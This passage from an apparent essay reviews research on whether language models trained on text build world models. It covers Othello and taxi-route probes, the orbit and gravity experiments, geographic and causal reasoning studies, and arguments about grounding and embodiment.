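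This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and uses it. But Othello is a favourable case, because the rules and the list of moves leave only one possible board. The board also determines which sequences of moves can follow, so a complete model of the sequences and a model of the board are nearly equivalent.

Linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labeled the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works when each disc is labeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc that stays black switches between these two labels after every move. Converting between these labels and black or white requires combining the label with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. The extra layer in the earlier probe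 presumably did this conversion. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network did not represent the board.

The result also extends to larger and newer networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and the features were very similar across models.

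How the network computes the board is more contentious. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites work which found that an Othello model's calculations amount to "bags of heuristics". On this account, the model uses many local rules that each handle some kinds of position, and has no general procedure for updating the whole board. This is compatible with the accurate probes, because enough such rules could still give the right board nearly every time. But we might expect mistakes in positions that few of the rules cover.

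### A street map from taxi directions

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In one hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for tests of longer continuations.

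One of their tests, *compression*, takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The other, *distinction*, takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Distinction is scored by recall, the share of real differences that the network finds, and precision, the share of the differences it finds that are real.

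They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions on a street map with 4,580 intersections. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed, and a third from random walks through the city. A perfect map would score 1 on every test in the table.

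| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. But when the researchers gave each turn a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99 to 69 per cent. For the random-walk network, 97 per cent of routes were valid even when each turn had a 50 per cent chance of replacement.

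The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. To fit those routes, the map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

The distinction scores may underrate the networks trained on short routes. A perfect predictor of efficient trips would give almost no probability to a legal but pointless turn, so it would miss many real differences between intersections. It would have learned the drivers' habits correctly, just as a perfect predictor of text learns what people tend to write. The compression test doesn't have this problem, since the rest of an efficient trip should depend only on where the taxi is and where it is going. But it is strict, because a pair of routes fails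 if the network allows even one continuation after one route and not after the other.

The random-walk network fails half of these pairs, even though a probe finds the taxi's current intersection 99 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible if the activations encode both the taxi's location and irrelevant details of its route, and the predictions depend on both. Such a network has much of the information in a map but doesn't consistently treat different routes to the same intersection as equivalent.

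Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours. A network trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. They also gave eight large language models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further statements were possible were consistent only 21 per cent of the time. The most consistent model, a version of Qwen 1.5, reached 53 per cent.

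Random data contain more varied situations than purposeful data, which would explain why networks trained on them formed better models of the state. The random data were also more plentiful, with 20 million random Othello games against about 140,000 championship games. But more data of the same kind apparently didn't help much in the taxi experiment, where the network trained on routes based on altered street lengths did no better on compression than the one trained on the true shortest routes, despite having ten times as many routes. Most human writing is purposeful, so it may resemble the taxi routes more than the random walks, although it covers far more kinds of situations than either.

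### Orbits without gravity

If a learner uses some hidden state to make predictions, that state should affect what it concludes from a few new examples. Suppose someone tells the newspaper reader that the ferry did not run on three days, all of which had floods. If she thinks about the river, she will expect the ferry to stop on other flood days too, however the newspaper described them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues use this idea to test a network. They *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, and examine how it generalises.

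"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" uses planetary motion as its main example. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws, recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, and trained a transformer on these records. It predicted positions in solar systems it had never encountered with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

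For a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same method recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

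Part of the task may have been impossible. The force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the orbit if the planet is much lighter than its sun, so a record of positions gives little information about it. This doesn't explain why the formulas also get distance wrong, since anyone can calculate distance from the positions. Vafa and his co-authors also cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. A learner that starts with the right assumptions can therefore reach the right conclusion from the data.

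The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately from the geometry of ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with forces. The transformer may have done something similar, since a model can evidently reach low loss on positions without learning the force law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why the force law failed to appear, uses Kepler's geometry as an analogy for predicting what happens next and Newton's laws as an analogy for understanding why.

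Surprisingly, a transformer trained on Othello did no better on the same test than an untrained one. The networks were fine-tuned on small datasets that assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, then checked for whether they gave the same answer to different lists of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and the untrained one 0.71. Another experiment suggests a reason. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal next moves unchanged, so it seems to generalise from what determines the next move more than from the board itself.

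These results are compatible with the intervention experiments on Othello-GPT. A probe trained on many labelled boards can find information that the network doesn't rely on when it learns something new from a few examples. Saying that a network "has" the board can mean that the board can be read from the network, that it affects the network's predictions, or that the network can apply it to a new task. Othello-GPT clearly has the board in the first two senses, but these results suggest that networks of this kind do badly on the third.

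### Places and dates in ordinary text

Nobody has a complete list of the latent states behind ordinary text, but some facts about the world are easy to check. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran inputs such as the names of places and historical figures through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to output latitude and longitude, or a date.

| What the probe had to find | Number of names | R² for the largest model |
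|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Year in which a historical figure died | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| Publication date of a news headline | 28,389 | 0.75 |

Accuracy generally increased with model size, so newer models may contain more detailed information than the ones tested. The poor result for New York fits the earlier calculation about the bridge's weight limit, since few documents depend on the position of an individual school or bus depot.

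Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the geography might come from the probe rather than the network. If the network recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could still score well by learning each country's location from its training examples and putting every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they trained probes on places from all countries but one, then used them on the missing country. They measured error as the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true position than the place itself, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into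 latitude and longitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual units whose activity tracked location or date. When they fixed the activity of one such unit at different levels, the smallest Llama-2 model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song or book came out. The model therefore uses at least some of this information. However, a city's coordinates don't describe how anything changes, and Gurnee and Tegmark claim only that such representations are ingredients of a world model.

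Elan Barenholtz, who argues that language needs no link to the world, disputes even this conclusion. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), he ran the same kind of probe on *static word vectors*. Each word has one vector, a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words it tends to appear with. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, without using a network to process it. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death.

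Llama-2 did considerably better. But Barenholtz found that its advantage lay mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, every method put items in order poorly. When he used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles instead of words, they matched Llama-2's smallest model on the year of death and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates. (Those vectors have an advantage, because Wikipedia's links already show which of several places called Washington a writer means.)

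Barenholtz makes the same objection to a result about a newer model. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues reported that they could read a fictional character's emotion from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even in stories that never named the emotion. Barenholtz used his static vectors on stories that another model had written from the same instructions. He could distinguish stories about a given emotion from stories about 11 others with a score of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Stories about grief share vocabulary, so a method that only averages word vectors can often recognise them.

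Barenholtz is right that a successful probe can't show that a network has gone beyond word associations. But his results don't rule this out, and his comparison leaves out interventions. In one respect, his results even make it more plausible. If averages of simple word statistics predict half of the variation in places' locations, text must carry a great deal of information about geography.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how the information gets there. They assume that how often two words of a certain kind appear together depends only on the distance between the things they name. For months, this means that April and June appear together about as often, relative to chance, as July and September, because both pairs are two months apart. In symbols,

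P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j),

where C is a function that gives more weight to short distances. They prove that word vectors learned from such statistics follow waves. If x is a month's position in the year, measured so that the year runs from −1 to 1, its first two coordinates are proportional to cos(πx) and sin(πx), which puts the months on a circle. Further coordinates are faster and usually smaller waves. Years of history form a rippled curve instead, because they don't repeat. A linear probe can recover the date by adding up the waves with suitable weights, and each extra wave makes the answer more precise. Both word vectors and large language models show these shapes.

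The researchers then deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together and trained the word vectors again. The circle survived as long as the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to a latent variable, the time of year, which affects how often many other words appear. Training could therefore recover the order of the months from words like "snow" and "harvest", even if no sentence mentioned two months. In this case, the hidden cause produces the word associations, so explanations based on either one are compatible.

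Like the ring of weekdays described earlier, the circle doesn't show which point is which. Only its relations to other words can identify the points, and those words need labels too.

### A city with its name removed

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) avoided the probe's problem by asking the model directly. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five real cities with invented names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. No single training example identified a hidden city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures from the original training text.

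When asked which city the invented name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. They also gave a 57 per cent probability to the right local food in multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers came from neighbouring countries. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Models given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, essentially failed, so the fine-tuned models seem to have worked out the city's identity during training.

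This is better evidence of usable geographic knowledge than a linear probe provides, because the researchers never supplied the answer. The models combined thousands of separate figures and connected the result to what they had already learned about Paris. They might still have done this without a map, since ordinary text contains many distances between cities and a model could identify the city whose known distances best fit the new ones. The models estimated distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres but did worse on cities near the hidden one, where a map should have helped. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in the fine-tuning data.

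The same method worked for some other hidden facts. Models fine-tuned on the results of individual coin flips could distinguish, to some extent, between coins that landed heads 70 and 80 per cent of the time. Models fine-tuned on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition, but did poorly on more complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them.

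### When the world is itself text

Some experiments that appear to test for world models can't distinguish a model of the world from a model of text. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate five text environments, such as ALFWorld, a simulated household. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the model predicts the written response. After fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave exactly the right response 99.9 per cent of the time in ALFWorld and 70.6 per cent in TextWorld, a set of text adventures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples and no fine-tuning, was right 77 per cent of the time in ALFWorld.

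Each environment has a hidden state, such as what is inside a closed drawer. But in ALFWorld, the researchers gave the model a full written description of the initial state, so the drawer's contents were in its input. TextWorld provides no such description, which may be one reason the model scored lower there. Another may be that a correct response in different words counted as an error. In both environments, the model succeeds if it predicts the next piece of text, and a predictive state is enough for that.

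In another test, agents chose actions in the simulated environment, and those actions were then replayed in the real one. In ALFWorld, the replays succeeded about 96 per cent as often as agents working in the real environment throughout. In TextWorld, one weaker agent succeeded every time in the simulation but only 69 per cent of the time in the replay, so the simulator must have treated some failed attempts as successful. The test shows how closely the simulator's dynamics match the real environment's, but the real environment is also a program that exchanges text.

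In the abstract of the 2025 version, Li, Wang and colleagues claimed that well-trained models "maintain coherent latent state". In the version they presented at a computational linguistics conference (2026), they changed this to "capture coherent environment dynamics", which fits the evidence better. To show that a model tracks the hidden state, they could probe its activations for the contents of a drawer before the agent opens it, then alter those activations and see whether the contents change in later responses.

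### Where the structure is found and what breaks it

The experiments differ in how much hidden structure they find, partly because they test for different things.

| Study | Hidden structure | How complete | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* | Beliefs about a few latent states | Almost complete | The final layer can drop what the next token doesn't need |
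| Li and colleagues (Othello) | The board | 98% of squares | More errors after training on championship games |
| Vafa and colleagues (taxis) | The street map | Location correct, map inconsistent | Detours |
| Vafa and colleagues (orbits) | Newton's law of gravity | Not found | Learning to predict forces |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Coordinates and dates | Good for the world, poor for New York | Countries missing from the probe's training |
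| Treutlein and colleagues | A hidden city | Named 56% of the time | Distances to nearby cities |

Networks recover hidden structure best when every part of it soon affects the text, as the argument from prediction would lead one to expect. Each disc on an Othello board affects which moves are legal, so a network that loses track of a disc soon has a higher loss. The force on a planet never appears in the record of its positions, and a network can predict those positions well without calculating the force. The position of a school in New York affects few documents, so getting it wrong adds little to the loss.

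Tests that change the task reveal more faults than probes do. The taxi networks looked almost perfect until researchers forced them off their routes, and the orbit network did too until it had to predict forces. These tests matter more for claims about world models in the sense used here, because a world model should let someone predict how the state behaves in situations the original text did not cover. A failure after fine-tuning is less conclusive, because the network might contain the information in a form that the new training fails to use.

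### Facts and reports of facts

In all the small worlds, the observations are reliable. Every recorded Othello move is legal, every list of directions follows real streets, and the simulated planets were where the data put them. So these experiments can't show what a network does when the text it learns from contradicts what happened.

The results on geography have the same limitation, because reference works are mostly right about where cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. A map recovered from text is therefore evidence that writers describe a place consistently, whether or not the place exists.

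Barenholtz lists several studies that trained probes on models' activations to separate true statements from false ones, and one by Zhu and colleagues (2024) that decoded what a character in a story believes. If a model represents the two separately, it distinguishes facts from at least some people's beliefs. But he also cites two studies, by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) and by Farquhar and colleagues (2023), as evidence that truth probes fail to generalise in basic ways. A probe that separates true from false statements in its own examples might instead have learned to detect what most writers assert, or what sounds like an encyclopedia.

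To tell whether a language model has modeled the world or only what people say about it, researchers need cases where most documents are wrong but the training text contains enough evidence to correct them. Suppose a thousand articles call a town's bridge Roman, but the builders' accounts, also in the training text, record payments for its stone in 1780. A model of what people say would date the bridge to Roman times regardless of the accounts. A model of the town could use the accounts to date it to the eighteenth century and still predict that the next article will call it Roman. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes infer a fact that no document states, but in their experiment no document contradicted it.

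## Whether text differs in kind from sight and action

A visitor who doubts that the town's bridge is Roman can go and look at its stones, whereas a text-trained model can only compare documents. According to the parity argument, though, the visitor's brain has no direct contact with the stones either. It receives electrical impulses from the eyes, ears and skin, and has to work out from them what is outside. If partial observability confined a text-trained model to modelling its own signals, it would also confine people to modelling nerve impulses. People do know about rivers and bridges, so partial observability alone can't prevent the model from knowing about them.

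The theorems support this reasoning. An observation kernel is a table of probabilities, and the mathematics is the same whether the observations are words or impulses. Nayebi points out that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour. This applies to any agent that doesn't see the state, including a person.

But the parity argument doesn't show that all signals are equally informative. Someone at a window can learn how often it rains, while someone who reads only the single unreliable reporter can't, even though both depend on signals. If text differs in kind from sight, it must be because of some particular feature of text. Candidates include the facts that writers already understand what they describe, that their words have meaning only by convention, that they choose what to mention, and that their readers can't choose what to observe.

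### Reports in a conventional code

A sentence about a river depends on what its writer believes about the river, whereas light from the river does not. Text therefore passes on errors that writers share, but also conclusions that would be hard to reach by looking. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, the cognitive scientist Trott repeats the example of Stubbs, a cat who was mayor of Talkeetna, Alaska, from 1997 to 2017, a fact nobody could learn by watching him. People also rely on testimony for much of what they know, but a text-trained model relies on it entirely.

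Convention seems to separate text from sight more sharply, because a town could swap the words "rain" and "dry" but could not change how light forms an image in the eye. Neighbouring points on a riverbank produce neighbouring points in the image, so the image shares some of the bank's structure. But the signals that leave the eye are still a code. An impulse in the optic nerve is not itself wet or grey, and the brain has to learn what patterns of impulses indicate. This code is more stable than a language and preserves more detail, but it also needs interpreting.

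A more serious effect of convention is that people write easily only about things their language has words for. Trott's *Language models and the ineffable* draws on work by Stephen Levinson and Asifa Majid about experiences that are hard to describe. English speakers agree much more on words for what they see than on words for what they smell, but the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as sights. So if a model trained on English learns little about smells, the cause may be English rather than language in general. Faces and pain are also hard to describe, but not impossible. The McGill Pain Questionnaire, for example, offers patients groups of words such as "pulsing", "throbbing" and "beating", which together indicate a rhythmic pain.

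Trott also identifies a problem with measuring what text leaves out. A test of a text-only model consists of written questions and answers. If an experience can't be put into words, no such test can detect that the model lacks it, and if it can, the model could in principle have learned those words from text. High scores on written tests are therefore weak evidence that text omits nothing important.

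### What writers leave out

Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days in a dry town. The local newspaper is always truthful about the weather but doesn't always mention it. It reports rain on 90 per cent of rainy days and dry weather on only 10 per cent of dry days, because dry weather is not news. The word "rain" appears in 18 per cent of issues and "dry" in 8 per cent, and the other 74 per cent don't mention the weather. A reader who counted only the weather reports would conclude that it rains on 69 per cent of days.

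A more careful reader would allow for the days when the paper didn't mention the weather, but still couldn't work out the chance of rain. The back issues give only two independent frequencies, and there are three unknowns: the chance of rain, the chance of a mention when it rains, and the chance of a mention when it doesn't. Any chance of rain from 18 to 92 per cent fits the back issues. Someone at a window avoids this problem because they see the dull days as well as the interesting ones. Reading other newspapers could also solve it if their editors chose independently what to print, but would help less if they all found the same things dull.

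Sight is selective too, since people can't see infrared light or what is behind them. But people can see a wall in front of them whether or not anyone finds it worth reporting. Text omits what writers choose not to mention, and these gaps are probably largest for things that everyone already knows how to do.

### Colour without sight

People blind from birth know about colour only from what others tell them. According to Trott, studies going back to the 1980s found that their judgements of which colours are similar often correlate closely with those of sighted people, though blind people's judgements vary more from person to person.

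He also describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim and others asked blind and sighted people about the colours of various objects. Sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did about what colour an object commonly is. But the two groups gave the same pattern of answers when asked how likely two examples picked at random are to have the same colour. Both said that two strawberries or two fire engines are more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. They also gave similar reasons, such as nature for fruit and people's needs or tastes for manufactured things.

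Nearly all the sighted participants said that polar bears are white for camouflage in the snow, while some blind participants said that they are black to absorb heat. They had the wrong colour but a sensible explanation, and polar bears do have black skin under their fur. Kim and her co-author Marina Bedny conclude that people not only store what they hear about appearances but fit it into causal theories of how animals live and why people make things, and then draw inferences.

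This counts against the view that nobody can learn about colour without seeing it. It is less helpful as a guide to text-only models, which have no senses, because blind people can still touch fur, feel the sun's warmth and move around among the things that others describe.

### Asking models about the senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a wider range of knowledge. They asked four language models to rate about 4,400 English words on 18 features and compared the answers with ratings other researchers had collected from people. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting something is, had no explicit connection with a sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, including how much people experience a thing by smelling it, and five concerned movement, including how much they experience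 it through actions of the hand or leg.

For each feature, the researchers compared how closely a model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Model | Image training | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
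| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Across the four models, this comes to 16 of 28 comparisons for the other features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. The models' ratings for movement still matched human ratings to some extent. GPT-4's ratings for hand and arm actions had a correlation of 0.66 with average human ratings, compared with 0.93 for pleasantness.

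Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor results on movement, and the ratings fit both. People may write about movement less, or understanding it may depend more on having a body. The first would be an effect of what writers leave out, which more varied text could reduce, while the second would be a limit on text itself.

The researchers also examined whether training on images helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that are linked to vision in human ratings, such as how easily people can imagine a thing. The strength of that link accounted for 70 per cent of the variation across features in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

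These pairs of models differ in much more than images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. This suggests that more text or better training could explain at least part of GPT-4's advantage. A cleaner experiment would train two models in the same way on the same text and give images to only one of them.

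The task is also limited because its ratings measure knowledge about human experience, which people often write about. A model can know that people experience flowers largely by smell without knowing anything about what a rose smells like. At first the models objected that they had no bodies, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience a thing to how much human beings do.

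Models also differ from people when the task leaves open what to mention. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 language models, two experiments in which people had listed the properties of abstract concepts. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's, which often involve feelings, social situations and the body. The paper also found evidence that Google's Gemma models have internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life. Models may therefore have some of this information without using it as people do.

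### Watching and intervening

A reader also can't change anything and see what happens. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per person, with a correlation of 0.79 in one dataset from 2012. The likely explanation is wealth, which pays for both chocolate and research. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to distinguish observing from intervening.

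In their simplified version, three fair coins decide each country's fate. The first decides whether the country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and wins many prizes if the third does. Poor countries do neither. Every country that eats a lot of chocolate must be rich, so half of these countries win many prizes. Only a quarter of all countries do. If a charity made every country eat a lot of chocolate, the share of prizewinners would stay at a quarter. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

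P(many prizes | much chocolate) = 1/2, but P(many prizes | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4.

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets a quantity from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. A third kind of question, a *counterfactual*, is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

The causal hierarchy theorem states that observations alone don't determine the answers to questions about interventions. A learner also needs assumptions about what causes what. Because the theorem applies to any passive observer, someone who watched every chocolate bar and prize ceremony in person, but never changed anything, would have the same difficulty as someone who read about them. The theorem therefore distinguishes acting from observing, but not sight from text.

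### Reciting causes or learning to find them

Text even has an advantage over observation alone, because it often contains explicit statements of what causes what. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem. A scientist could infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many cities, while a language model can learn the conclusion from Wikipedia. They conjecture that language models are "causal parrots", which answer causal questions correctly only because the training text contained the facts and repeating them lowered the loss.

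They admit that they can't prove this. A proof would have to identify where the causal facts in the training text came from and show that repeating them was the best way to lower the loss. They instead tested what models could do. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions that gave a chain such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, though an earlier version of the paper may have been in its training data. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 also correctly answered every question about chains of invented things, such as "Quab" and "Blaong", whose causes it couldn't have learned from text. But these prompts supplied the causal links, so the model only had to combine them.

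Discovering causal relations seems to be harder for language models. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites 2023 work by Wu and colleagues, which found that models could identify causal relations they had already encountered but failed to infer new ones from statistical evidence.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, object that text is not purely observational. It contains reports of experiments, and reading about an experiment still provides experimental evidence. A passive learner might also learn how to experiment, which is more general than learning the results.

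To test this, they built systems of five quantities, A to E, connected differently each time. An expert program changed each quantity in turn to find the connections, then used them to maximize a chosen quantity. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert. In all the training records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It carried out its own experiments, found the connection and did nearly as well as possible. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to any rule based on correlations.

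They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a written puzzle, the model had to find out by experiment whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of these possibilities. Chinchilla could still solve puzzles where the third was correct, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

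In another experiment, the rewarded objects were unusual in colour, shape and texture at once, so a network couldn't tell from the examples alone which property mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects with an unusual shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

These results refute the idea that a passive learner can only repeat particular causal facts, but they are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network discovered the new connection by intervening. When the researchers only let it observe at that stage, it could not succeed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues also note that their systems were small, that the records came from a competent experimenter, and that active learning is usually more effective. A model trained on ordinary text must learn from less orderly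 accounts of experiments, many of which leave out failures.

### Newer models in a laboratory

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a task that they can't solve by reciting facts. In each simulated laboratory, randomly chosen equations connect the properties of a crystal, such as its temperature and radiation. The model reads some past measurements, changes properties of one crystal, and predicts the frequency of another that obeys the same equations. The researchers also score the model's account of the causes using F1, which combines the share of real causal links that the model finds with the share of its claimed links that are real. A perfect score is 1.

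| GPT-5.2 with six quantities | Correct predictions | F1 for causal links |
|---|---|---|
| Past measurements only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Measurements and its own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

GPT-5.2 predicted well without experiments, using a mostly wrong account of the causes. With experiments, its account was much better but its predictions were somewhat worse. The 0.80 is hard to reconcile with the conjecture that models give correct causal answers only by repeating facts, because nobody had written about these crystals. However, its developers trained it on more than text prediction, so its success doesn't show what a model can learn from text prediction alone.

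Reading records of experiments was a poor substitute for choosing the experiments. When the smaller GPT-5-mini received ready-made records of interventions in systems of four quantities, it predicted correctly 90 per cent of the time, but its F1 score fell. Models also tended to stop too early, leaving about half of their permitted experiments unused, and the failed runs ended with explanations that contradicted the model's own data. Adding a step that checked the explanation against the data raised the success rate from 48 to 60 per cent.

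### What an agent must know about its actions

Nayebi connects interventions with the necessity theorems. Corollary 1 concerns an agent that sees the whole state and has low average regret, so that an outsider can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, these are approximately the probabilities of what happens when someone *does* the action:

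P(next state | present state, do(action)).

For the sluice operator, this is the chance that opening the gate would end a flood. It can differ from how often past floods ended after someone opened the gate, because earlier operators may have opened it only when they knew the rain was stopping.

By Corollary 2, even an agent that knows the effects of all its actions may not know the answer to a counterfactual. Suppose that the operator opened the gate and the flood ended, and we ask whether it would have ended with the gate shut. The operator knows that a flood ends with probability 0.7 if the gate is open and 0.3 if it is shut. If every flood that would end with the gate shut would also end with it open, the probability that this one would have ended anyway is 0.3/0.7, or 43 per cent. If the floods that would end with the gate shut are exactly those that opening it would prolong, the probability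 is zero. What the operator knows is compatible with either answer and with anything in between. The same limit applies to people.

Neither corollary applies directly to someone who sees only part of the state, for whom several accounts of the hidden state may still fit.

### When a model's output changes what it reads

Many current systems let a language model write a program, run it and read the result. This supplies the outputs that Bender and Koller left out of their Java example. The model can test two hypotheses against each other by writing a program that would give different results under each, and the result doesn't depend on what programmers believe. If a thousand programmers wrongly write on forums that a function sorts a list, running it once can show that it doesn't.

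The result still arrives as text, but no author has decided whether it was worth mentioning or adjusted it to fit an opinion. Similarly, a thermometer's log is text, but it has more in common with a view through a window than with a newspaper article. Most training text therefore differs from sight more because people wrote it than because it consists of words.

A model that can run code still observes only part of the world: what happens inside the computer and what any connected instruments measure. In the town with one unreliable reporter, the model couldn't calculate how often it rains, but it could find out by running a program that reads a rain gauge. What the model learns this way lasts only as long as it stays in context or in stored notes, unless developers use it for further training.

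### The case for a body

The computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world, and that it won't learn to do so from text, even with pictures added. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper because the game consists of symbols, but they can't sweep a floor or wash dishes that way. The list of moves in Othello also determines the state of the whole board, whereas we have no reason to think that a description in words determines the state of a kitchen.

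Spiegel also doubts that models understand the objects they talk sensibly about. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical but absurd. A person rejects it because fridges are bigger than apples, but a model could reject it by learning, as if it were a rule of grammar, that "the fridge" doesn't go before "is in the apple". With enough such rules, the model would sound as if it knew about sizes.

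This is possible, but the rules would take a lot of capacity to store. For 1,000 objects there are nearly a million ordered pairs, whereas 1,000 approximate sizes would answer most of the same questions. Limited capacity therefore favors learning the sizes. Spiegel's argument is stronger for knowledge that people rarely write down in any form, such as how hard to grip a wet plate.

Adding images doesn't answer his objection. Most image training is also passive, and he argues that developers usually process each kind of data separately and then join the results, which may not produce coherent concepts. He also points out that models learn from the concepts people already have. The text contains the word "flood" but little of the long process by which people came to group certain events under that name. A system that had to act, fail and try again might learn to form new concepts.

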